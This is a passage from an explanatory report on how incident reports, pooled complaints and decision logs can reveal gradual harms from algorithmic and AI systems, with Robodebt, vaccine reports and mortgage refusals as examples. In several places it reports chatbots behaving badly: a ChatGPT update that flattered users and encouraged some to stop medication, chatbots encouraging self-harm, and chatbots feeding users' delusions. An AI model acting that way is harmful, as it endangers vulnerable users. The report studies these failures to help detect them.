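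Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes in a device's training data or conditions of use, and check its performance across groups. Such reports would describe the device's overall performance rather than one patient's case, but they would miss changes that the manufacturer hadn't noticed. The EU's AI Act doesn't fill this gap either. Article 73(10) limits the Act's reports on AI medical devices to infringements of fundamental rights law and leaves other injuries to separate rules on medical devices.

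### Grouping small incidents

If single reports look trivial, an authority can assess related ones together. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, included this step in a scheme for deciding which incidents need an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses?
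3. Does it need immediate action whatever the harm so far, as with the theft of a powerful model?
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as one cluster.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale of severity?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
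8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The assessor then escalates the incident, issues a lesser alert or discards it. Gomez and colleagues tried the scheme on ten documented cases. They escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three: a military targeting system, an alleged poison plot in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a role, and a company's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a violent user.

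Two of the escalated cases involved cumulative harm. In one, thousands of people used the chatbot Grok's image generator to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other was psychological harm among chatbot users. The evidence for it included OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of distress.

Neither case would have passed if the assessors had considered its parts one by one. A single image scored 2 or 3 for severity, below the required 4. For a single conversation, nobody could say whether the harm would have happened without the AI. The fourth criterion allowed the assessors to group the images into one cluster and the conversations into another, and they judged each cluster severe enough to escalate.

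That last step is less well supported than the result suggests. Gomez and colleagues also report that neither cluster reached level 4 in any category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for adding categories. The escalations therefore seem to have been based on the assessors' judgement that the overall harm was severe.

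Another difficulty is that these cases were already well known. Outside researchers had counted the images, and a company had published figures on its users. A cluster of incident reports can only include cases that somebody has filed, so the test doesn't show that clustering would uncover a cumulative harm nobody knew about. (Statistical pooling, which looks for unusual patterns among individual reports, is a different method.) Still, existing AI laws don't even include clustering. Gomez and colleagues contrast them with DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, which require banks to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

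### Standing conditions and tolerances

The psychological harm case exposed a problem that clustering can't solve. A continuous, worldwide harm meets the cross-border criteria every day. If the authorities escalate it each time, escalation soon becomes meaningless, but if they don't, a serious harm never gets their attention. Gomez and colleagues call such a harm a standing condition, meaning that it continues at a low level across many people, with no clear start, end or single event. They argue that rules built around events, including their own eight criteria, cannot handle it.

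Their alternative is tolerance-based monitoring, which means tracking the level of a harm and raising an alarm when it goes outside preset limits. The idea comes from finance. Banks don't expect fraud to disappear, so a bank that normally loses five cents to fraud on every $100 of payments might investigate if losses reach seven cents. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

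For AI, Gomez and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Agree on categories of harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on users at risk, but they measured overlapping rather than identical problems, so nobody can compare the figures or add them up. Banks faced the same obstacle until the international rules called Basel II gave them common categories for recording losses.
2. Measure continuously. The figures published so far are snapshots from single studies, which cannot show a trend.
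3. Set the tolerances. An alarm might follow a sudden spike above the baseline, a sustained rise over a set period, or the crossing of a fixed level.

Gomez and colleagues say the useful trigger for an alarm is an abnormal change in harm rather than its presence. This works for a problem like fraud, which nobody can eliminate, but it would miss the billing program that overcharges everyone by 40 cents a month, because that harm never changes. Only a fixed limit would catch it. An alarm based on change also needs a baseline that stays the same. If the benefits office reset its baseline every month, the slow rise in wrongful refusals might never set off the alarm.

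The comparison with finance is also weaker than it first appears. Fraud often costs a bank money, so the losses show up in its accounts and the bank has a reason to measure them. An AI company doesn't directly lose money when a user becomes more isolated. Gomez and colleagues similarly argue that developers hold nearly all the data on the early signs of harm and have the least incentive to report it. Without common rules, each company would in effect choose its own baseline. Even with such rules, a reliable baseline would need sustained data collection, probably across several companies.

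### What a rising count can mean

Suppose an incident database records three times as many cases this year as last. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count mixes three things, which can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

A hypothetical system has 1 million uses in its first year and causes one harm per 1,000 uses. People report 2% of those harms, so 1,000 harms produce 20 reports. In the second year there are 3 million uses, but improvements cut the rate to one harm per 2,000 uses. Press interest also doubles the share of harms that people report to 4%, so 1,500 harms produce 60 reports. The number of reports has tripled, although total harm has risen by half and harm per use has halved.

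To separate these factors, Mengesha and colleagues first define a precise question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count, and over what period. They then estimate the total harm and the exposure in two successive periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as a register of vehicle crashes. Failing that, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst declines to give an estimate. Otherwise the two trends place the harm in one of four categories:

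| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

These labels describe direction only. A "mitigating" harm can still be large and growing in total, if use grows faster than safety improves.

### A case study on chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to conversations in which people in the United States sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They asked how often in 2024 and 2025 the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

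The counts from the incident databases were confusing. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but those 12 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms because a few described problems that affected many users. The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

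They therefore built estimates from other sources. They started with the number of ChatGPT users, scaled it up to cover other chatbots, and took the American share. They estimated exposure from OpenAI's figure for how many users have such conversations in a given week. OpenAI's tests of its own models gave them a rough share of bad responses: 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

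| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm rose while harm per conversation fell by almost half, so the case counts as "mitigating". But the numbers are very uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each estimate of harm could be off by a factor of two in either direction, with 95% confidence. The true figure would then be between 1.2 and 4.8 million for 2024, and between 2 and 8 million for 2025. These ranges overlap, so even the rise in total harm is not certain. For exposure they used a factor of 1.5, and both factors were rough guesses. Their simulation gave a weight of 59% to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating".

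The simulation may also miss a weakness in the sources. The estimates of harm and exposure use the same user numbers and the same frequency of conversations, which largely cancel out when one estimate is divided by the other, so the result depends mainly on OpenAI's tests of its own models. Those tests used especially challenging conversations and may overstate the share of bad responses in ordinary ones. They also provide little evidence about apps built around fictional characters, which are popular with teenagers and may behave quite differently.

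Comparing whole years also hides a reversal. On the same assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week received a bad response in January 2024 and about 29,000 in December 2025, although the number of users had grown sevenfold. The yearly total rose because the better models arrived only in the second half of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period, so an auditor who has monthly data should use it.

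The method can show a trend even when records are poor. If a database captures 1% of harms in both years, the trend will still be right even though the totals are far too low. This fails if reporters suddenly take an interest in the subject. The method also doesn't help when nobody can measure exposure. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

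### Where incident reports work well

Incident reports are often the best available evidence of failures that are rare, severe or unforeseen. One or two can be enough to justify an investigation, even if the failure rate is unknown. The two missed alerts on the hospital monitoring platform would barely affect an average over millions of readings, but they point to a fault that could kill someone. The scheme that Gomez and colleagues tested also worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign.

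A report can also describe circumstances that a statistic leaves out. Jiao and colleagues include a case where a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. An error rate would count this as one false alarm. The report shows that the serious harm came from sending armed police before a person had confirmed the alarm.

Incident reports remain useful alongside automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. People can also report types of harm that nobody thought to measure. Li and colleagues had to add a category to their list after finding that magazines had closed their online submission pages because they were receiving so much poor AI-written work. Each submission was a small burden on an editor,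 but the burden accumulated and became news when the magazines closed submissions.

Incident reports also set a lower bound on harm, because the true number of cases cannot be smaller than the number of confirmed ones. Reported cases need checking, since both deaths in the AI device reports that Babic and colleagues examined were apparently unrelated to the device, and most of the OECD monitor's 77 matches for 2025 were duplicates or general stories. For gradual harms, the bound is usually too low to be very useful. In the chatbot study, the bound rested on a handful of individual cases and a few broad reports, while the estimate for 2025 was 4 million conversations, most of them presumably far less serious than the cases that made the news. Mengesha and colleagues use the bound to rule out impossibly low estimates, which will matter more if reporting improves.

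## Complaints: handled one by one and pooled

Complaints come from people a system has affected, so they can record harms too small or ordinary to appear in the news stories that public incident databases draw on. Most organisations settle each complaint and close the file. Few pool complaints to look for patterns, so a fault that affects thousands of cases can last for years even when staff handle each complaint correctly.

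### How Robodebt outlasted its appeals

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments that it believed people had received in error. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the method, called income averaging, had five steps:

1. Take a person's income for the whole year from tax records.
2. Spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.
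3. Compare this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, ask the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If they failed to do so, demand repayment.

Suppose a student earns $26,000 in the first half of the tax year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits. She correctly reports zero income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging her income over the whole year assigns her $1,000 each fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight, her false debt is 13 × $450, or $5,850.

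The method gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. An expert who advised the Royal Commission on the scheme explained on Austaxpolicy, a tax policy site, that such a steady income is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours. It is especially unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The government had good evidence of the problem before the scheme started. Australian law bases these benefits on fortnightly income, and a government lawyer warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a digest of the Royal Commission's findings, describes a check made the same year by the Department of Human Services, which later ran the scheme. The department found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated by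 hand. Some of those differences may have been small or in the person's favour, so the figure doesn't measure the share of false debts. But the check was more or less the audit the scheme needed, and the department went ahead anyway.

*Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about $2,000 each. Several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts. Each case looked like a dispute about one person's payslips, but the fault was in the formula, and its scale became visible only when someone pooled the cases.

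People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, and many won. Bill Shorten, the government services minister after the scheme ended, said in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that from 2016 the tribunal had questioned the legal basis for averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* also refers to many rulings against averaging while the scheme continued.

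These rulings changed very little, partly because a successful appeal settled only the appellant's own debt. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* describes what happened after the tribunal member Terry Carney ruled against the department in 2017. An appeal by the department would have taken the case to the tribunal's second tier and made it public, but the department did not appeal. Instead, in the Royal Commission's words, it "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". An agency that expects to lose in public has an incentive to accept losses in individual cases rather than appeal them.

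No one in the department seems to have counted the losses either. The manager of its appeals branch told the Royal Commission that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, The New Daily reported. That is about 33 decisions per person. Even if the staff had no time to read them all, someone could have labelled each decision by its legal issue and counted how often averaging came up.

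Complaints were handled the same way. The Attorney-General's Department notes that the volume of complaints strained the complaints system in late 2016 and early 2017. Deaths by suicide may have led to reviews of the individual cases, but not to a review of how the scheme raised debts. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with her managers in 2016 and with the head of her department in January 2017, without success.

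The department published one overall figure, that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither number measured errors, because someone who never replied to a letter could end up with a debt based on averaging, and the 80% would include that debt whether or not the person owed anything. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of the 2,600 people selected had not responded to the department.

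The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was well placed to see the pattern, but concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reported that aspects of averaging were unlawful. That November, more than four years after the launch and almost three years after heavy public criticism began, the government stopped raising debts solely from averages. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

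The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that public rulings are not enough either. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay all their childcare benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over small paperwork mistakes. It chose which claims to check partly with an algorithm that used foreign nationality as a risk factor. Parents appealed, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Each defeat made the next appeal harder, unlike in Australia, where appellants won but hardly anyone saw the rulings. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, but the government did not resign over the affair until January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry.

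The Royal Commission recommended that Australian agencies identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier decisions and that a public body audit automated decisions. The government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. These measures suit a fault like Robodebt's, where every averaged debt used the same formula, so one well-reasoned ruling could have exposed the problem in all of them. They would be much less useful for finding a small gap between groups, because no single file contains the fault and someone who read every decision carefully might still miss it.

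### Comparing a group's share of reports with its share of users

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find such gaps by pooling reports about one system, such as a bank's lending algorithm. Each report needs to include little more than which groups the person belongs to. Groups can overlap, so a 30-year-old woman counts among women, people in their thirties and women in their thirties.

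Let μ be a group's share of all the system's users. The auditor chooses a factor β and tests whether the group's share of reports is more than β times μ. If people over 60 are 10% of a bank's loan applicants but file 17.5% of the complaints, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

Older applicants might file more complaints because the bank harms them more often or because they complain more readily. To separate the two, start with the reporting rate, which is the share of people in a group who file a report, whether or not the system harmed them. It can be written as a product:

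reporting rate = harm rate × reports per harm

A group's over-representation is its reporting rate divided by the reporting rate of all users. Dividing the group's product by the product for all users gives:

over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the average harm rate. Relative reporting is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number. If over-representation is at least β, and relative reporting is at most b, then:

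relative risk ≥ β / b

With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4, so members of the group suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average user, even if they file 25% more reports per harm.

Suppose the bank has 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 are over 60, and wrongly refuses 800 people in all. It receives 400 complaints, or 0.5 per wrongful refusal, and 70 of them come from the older applicants. If older applicants file at most 25% more complaints per wrongful refusal than average, they file at most 0.625, so their 70 complaints represent at least 112 wrongful refusals. The bank therefore wrongly refuses at least 11.2% of older applicants, compared with 8% of all applicants, so the rate for older applicants is at least 1.4 times the overall rate.

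The bank's true error count cancels out, so the auditor doesn't need to know it. But b is an assumption that the auditor can't confirm from the reports. If older applicants in fact file 75% more complaints per harm, the whole excess could come from their greater readiness to complain.

Under stronger assumptions, reports can also put a lower limit on a group's absolute rate of harm. In an example from Dai and colleagues, members of a group who suffer harm report at twice the average rate for all users, and the other members report at the average rate. If a fraction h of the group suffers harm, its over-representation is 2h + (1 − h), or 1 + h. A factor of at least 1.5 then means that the system harms at least half the group. This limit depends heavily on how much more often harmed members are assumed to report. Where most users have nothing to complain about, a victim may be 50 times as likely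 to report as the average user. The same factor of 1.5 would then show only that the system harms at least 1% of the group.

The comparison also requires the group's share of users, which often only the operator knows. It detects only unequal harm, so it would miss the 40-cent overcharge on electricity bills, where every group would complain in proportion to its size. A sudden rise in total complaints might reveal that fault, provided the overcharging began after the company started counting complaints.

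### Checking after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and an auditor would like to raise the alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but an ordinary statistical test isn't designed for repeated checks. Its 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single check on an amount of data fixed in advance. Each additional check adds another chance of being misled by a random streak. Ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the overall risk to about 19%, and with unlimited checks a false alarm is practically certain.

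A sequential test solves this problem by letting the auditor check after every new observation without exceeding the stated false alarm rate. Dai and colleagues try several versions, and the one that does best overall works like a series of bets.

The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 for each group and bets against the claim that the group's share of reports is no more than βμ. After each report, the money is multiplied by:

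1 + λ(x − βμ)

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. Suppose the group makes up 10% of users (μ = 0.1), the factor β is 2 and λ is 0.4, so βμ = 0.2. Each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.32, and each other report multiplies it by 0.92. If three of the first five reports come from the group, the $1 becomes 1.32³ × 0.92², or about $1.95.

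If the group's true share of reports is exactly 20%, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.32 + 0.8 × 0.92 = 1. If the share is lower, the auditor loses money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the risk of a false alarm. In a game that is fair or worse, the chance of ever turning $1 into $200 is at most 1 in 200. If the chance were higher, a gambler could stop on reaching $200 and come out ahead on average, which a fair game rules out. This limit covers the whole game, so the auditor can safely check the total after every report.

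Suppose the auditor follows ten groups and accepts a 5% risk (α = 0.05) of wrongly flagging any of them. Each group gets a tenth of that risk, 0.5%, so the alarm sounds when a group's money reaches $200. In practice it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply. Each report adds ln(1 + λ(x − βμ)) to the group's score, and the threshold is:

ln(number of groups / α) = ln(10 / 0.05) = ln 200 ≈ 5.30

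If 40% of reports come from the group, the average gain per report is 0.4 × ln 1.32 + 0.6 × ln 0.92, or about 0.061. The alarm then takes an average of about 5.30 / 0.061, or 87, reports to go off.

Tracking many groups lengthens the wait for an alarm surprisingly little, from about 49 reports with one group to about 125 with 100. The wait depends far more on the size of the excess. It is about 210 reports if the group's true share of reports is 30%, and about 770 if it is 25%, even though a group at 25% is still filing two and a half times its proportionate share.

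The wait also depends on the size of the bet, λ. With λ = 1, the wait at a 40% share falls to about 52 reports. But at a 25% share the money would tend to shrink, even though the group is over the limit, because the frequent losses outweigh the occasional gains. The auditor doesn't know the true share beforehand, so Dai and colleagues adjust λ between 0 and 1 as reports arrive.

They also recommend starting with a low β and raising it if alarms come quickly, which is statistically valid even when the same data are reused. An auditor who considers a relative risk of 1.2 unacceptable, and thinks relative reporting could be as high as 1.5, needs a β of 1.8 before concluding that the risk is unacceptable.

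### Tests on vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues first applied the method to a known case. COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. American patients, doctors and manufacturers report possible side effects to a national database called VAERS. The researchers went through its myocarditis reports in the order they arrived and tracked 29 groups defined by age and sex, with a 10% risk of at least one false alarm.

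With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8, as vaccination was opening to younger teenagers. With β = 3, it flagged the young men after 80 reports, on April 5. Doctors had already described individual cases, but studies confirming that young men were the group at greatest risk were published later.

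How quickly the betting test flags a group depends on the order of the reports. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which side effect to look for. They also had to estimate the number of vaccinated young men by multiplying the share of vaccinated people who were young by the share who were male, because the national figures did not break down age and sex together. A flag also doesn't show that the vaccine caused the cases. Myocarditis is more common in young men anyway, so they might be over-represented even if the vaccine had no effect. An investigator still has to compare the number of cases with the number expected without vaccination.

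The second test used American mortgage applications from 2019. The news outlet The Markup had found large racial gaps in approvals, even between applicants in similar financial positions. Dai and colleagues asked whether complaints could have revealed such gaps. They used data from three large lenders and followed 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. They counted applicants as harmed if a lender refused them even though their debts were low relative to their income.

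No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, refused applicants in good financial health were the most likely to report. In the second, everyone who was refused reported. In the third, those in the worst financial health were the most likely to report, so many reports did not reflect the harm in question. For the betting test, the table gives averages over 100 simulated orders of reports.

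| Who reports | Reports before first alarm (β = 1.2) | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first alarm (β = 1.8) | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the financially healthy | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly the financially struggling | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups with a substantially higher risk under all three patterns, which is better than the formula guarantees. Under the third pattern, at least one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per harm as average, so even β = 1.8 guarantees a relative risk of only 0.67, which is no evidence of extra harm. A faster test with a looser guarantee, at β = 1.6, raised the alarm after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05, close to no extra harm.

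Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the wait between 11 and 26 times as long. A lender with few customers might never receive 16,000 complaints, and by the time a large one did, the harm could have continued for years. The simulations also favored the method by assuming that whether people reported depended only on their finances. Real applicants may also stay silent because they distrust the authorities or don't speak the language of the form.

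### Harms that pooled complaints miss

Unequal reporting can hide a harm as easily as it can exaggerate one. If a system harms a group at twice the average rate, but the group files half as many reports per harm, its share of reports will match its share of users, and the test won't raise an alarm however many reports arrive. This could easily happen in a welfare system. Community Legal Centres Australia points out that some Robodebt recipients could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, and they are unlikely to have found it easier to file a complaint. Auditors can therefore learn much more from an alarm than from the lack of one.

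Auditors can sometimes measure reporting rates separately from the harm. If several people can report the same fallen tree, the number of repeat reports shows how readily a neighbourhood complains. A refused loan happens to one person, so there are no repeats to count. The auditor could instead interview a random sample of applicants, check their files and ask whether they complained. This would directly estimate relative reporting rates, though an auditor with access to so many files could probably measure the harm itself.

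Reporting can also change over time. If a campaign group urges its members to complain, their share of reports will rise even if the system treats them as before.

People who don't know that a system has harmed them may not report it. Pooling complaints partly helps, because people can report a bad outcome without knowing its cause. But pooling works well only if the outcome is fairly rare for everyone else. The identity check, for example, rejects 6% of one group and 2% of another. If the groups are the same size and everyone who fails complains, the first group files 75% of the complaints, one and a half times its share of users.

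The six-stage hiring process gives the opposite result. It rejects 9,878 of 10,000 applicants in the disadvantaged group and 9,844 of 10,000 in the favoured group. If every rejected applicant complained, the disadvantaged group would file 50.09% of the complaints. An auditor would need more than two million complaints to distinguish that share reliably from 50%, even though applicants in the disadvantaged group are 22% less likely to be hired than those in the favoured group. Only rejected applicants complain, and almost everyone in both groups is rejected, so the gap is visible only among the few who are hired.

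People can notice a harm but have no reason to connect it with its source, as happened with the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. American authorities approved it in 1999, and doctors prescribed it to millions of people, many of them older patients with arthritis. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial with about 2,600 patients. Those on the drug had about 15 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 1,000 patients a year, compared with about 8 for those on a placebo.

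About seven of every 15 such events among patients taking the drug were due to it, but a doctor treating one of them could not tell which. Heart attacks are not unusual in 65-year-olds, and few doctors would think to report one as a side effect. Myocarditis in a healthy young man a few days after a vaccination is much more likely to be reported. Researchers later estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Establishing the danger took comparisons between people who did and didn't take the drug.

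Many gradual harms from algorithms resemble the heart attacks more than the myocarditis. Someone who stays unemployed for three extra months because a job site ranks her low will probably blame the economy or herself. Poor sleep, loneliness and debt also have many causes, so people may not think to complain to the company whose app contributed to them.

### Designing a channel for reports

People already pool their experiences informally. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) examines cases where ordinary users found faults that a company's own checks had missed. Twitter had tested its automatic cropping tool for bias before using it, but a user noticed that it had cut a Black colleague out of a picture, and others then tried their own test images. In another case, a team spent months removing racial and gender bias from image-captioning software and learned only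 after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Users can contribute knowledge that developers lack, but these faults were visible on a screen and anyone could repeat the test.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) compares two problems with ChatGPT. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread across Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation. The press covered that problem, but OpenAI did not respond as decisively. It was probably harder to fix, but Dai and colleagues suspect that the form of the evidence also mattered. Likes and reposts on Twitter showed how many people agreed, while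 the Reddit threads read as individual stories.

Dai and colleagues propose instead a permanent channel for reports about a particular system, with a method for combining the reports and an agreed action if a pattern emerges. Two American systems show why the method and the agreed action matter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to the companies, which must reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came from analysing those complaints together, although the bureau has long said that complaints help it decide what to investigate. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), by contrast, was designed to detect unusual numbers of reports about a vaccine, and has led to the discovery of several side effects.

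Whoever sets up such a channel must first decide who runs it. The system's developer knows when it changed the software and can fix a fault at once, but it can ignore or hide the findings. An outside body can bring press attention or a lawsuit, but it sees little beyond the reports and may run out of money. The UberCheats extension, for example, no longer exists. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital with software that writes up doctors' appointments, falls in between. It can't rewrite the software, but it can press the supplier or change how its own staff use it.

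For gradual harm, the content of the form is probably more important, because it affects what people report. Dai and colleagues suggest that a form could accept accounts of a longer period as well as single bad answers, such as two weeks in which a chatbot kept telling someone's partner that they were a "chosen one". They would consider opening some channels to friends and relatives, who may notice a change that the user does not. Dates, locations and details about the person make it easier to find trends and compare groups, although a longer form may put people off.

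How people are invited to report also affects who responds. A button beside every decision reaches all users, while a social media advertisement reaches only those who see it. Paying for accurate reports could bring in more of them, or attract people who mainly want the money. Publishing interim results might encourage others with the same problem to come forward, but it could also create a feedback loop in which people report whatever problems have already been published.

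The administrator must also choose between looking for a particular harm and looking for anything unusual. The betting test looks for a particular harm and has a known false alarm rate, but someone must define the groups and the harm beforehand. Software that sorts written reports by topic can turn up problems nobody expected, though without the same statistical guarantee. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of posts in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that accounts of using it for therapy or companionship grew substantially after OpenAI released a new model in May 2024. Someone following the posts could have noticed the change almost as it happened, but could not have told from them how common such use was among all users or whether the new model had caused the increase.

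Finally, the administrator should decide in advance what will happen after an alarm. A developer might restore the previous version, and a hospital might restrict how its doctors use the software. An outside body might collect more data or prepare a legal case. Without that commitment, pooled complaints could end up like the tribunal's rulings on Robodebt, which were correct but had almost no effect on the scheme.

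## Records of decisions: measuring gaps between groups

A full log of decisions covers everyone, including the people a system favoured, whereas complaints come only from people who choose to complain. In the six-stage hiring process, the employer's records would reveal the gap between groups that complaints barely showed. With 10,000 applicants in each group, that gap is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

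### From a log to an estimate

Suppose an auditor receives a benefits office's log, with one row per claim. She has to choose an outcome to compare, such as all refusals or only those that a later review overturned. She also has to choose the groups, the period and the unit of analysis, which might be claims, claimants or offices. Any of these choices can create or hide a gap. If a few claimants file dozens of claims each, counting claims gives them too much weight and makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the gap grew from nothing to six points over four years, an average for the whole period would hide the growth.

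The auditor can then estimate the gap and its uncertainty. Say a lender approved 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women. The gap is two percentage points, but another 2,000 applicants would have produced a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much such estimates vary by chance:

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from −2.4 to +6.4 points. The lender may be approving women at a rate anywhere from about six points lower than men's to about two points higher.

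An audit should publish this interval as well as a pass or fail verdict. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran audits of the same models under different settings for the computer's arithmetic, which can change the outcome of borderline cases. A gap of more than five points counted as a fail. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval included the five-point limit changed, and none of the other 43 did.

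### How many decisions an audit needs

An auditor can work out in advance how much data a given gap requires. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between approval rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she needs this many decisions in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For rates of 50% and 48%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800. The gap is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the data required.

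| Approval rates | Decisions needed per group | Time at 200 per group per month |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 2 months |
| 50% and 45% | 1,562 | 8 months |
| 50% and 48% | 9,800 | 4 years |
| 50% and 49% | 39,200 | 16 years |

The gap in the top row has an impact ratio of 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, and a lender of this size could detect it within a quarter. Detecting the two-point gap, with a ratio of 0.96, would take four years, and by then the lender has probably replaced the model. An auditor with only 1,000 decisions per group would miss the two-point gap about 85% of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" from such an audit is very weak evidence against a gap of that size.

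Extra data on the larger group helps only up to a point. Even with unlimited records for men, the auditor would need about 4,900 decisions about women to detect the two-point gap. The problem is harder in medical audits. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing models that predict patients' risks, compares how often a model correctly identifies patients who have the outcome it predicts. Only those patients count, so an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap requires between 8,000 and 12,000 patients per group. The median group in its data had 308 patients, and no group had 8,000.

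Some groups are too small for any gap to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for different group sizes and refusal rates. For example, if a system refuses 80% of all applicants, refusing every member of a group of 13 would still not be significant at the 5% level, because the probability of 13 refusals at that rate is 0.8¹³, or 5.5%.

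A large sample doesn't help if the auditor has the wrong idea of what a fair system would produce. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) reports simulations of cities whose decisions were fair but varied from place to place for legitimate reasons. An audit that ignored this variation wrongly flagged 11.0% of the fair cities with a sample of 400, 16.4% with 800 and 21.4% with 1,600. When an audit correctly allowed for the variation, the rate stayed close to 5% at all three sample sizes.

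### How pooling hid gaps in a hiring study

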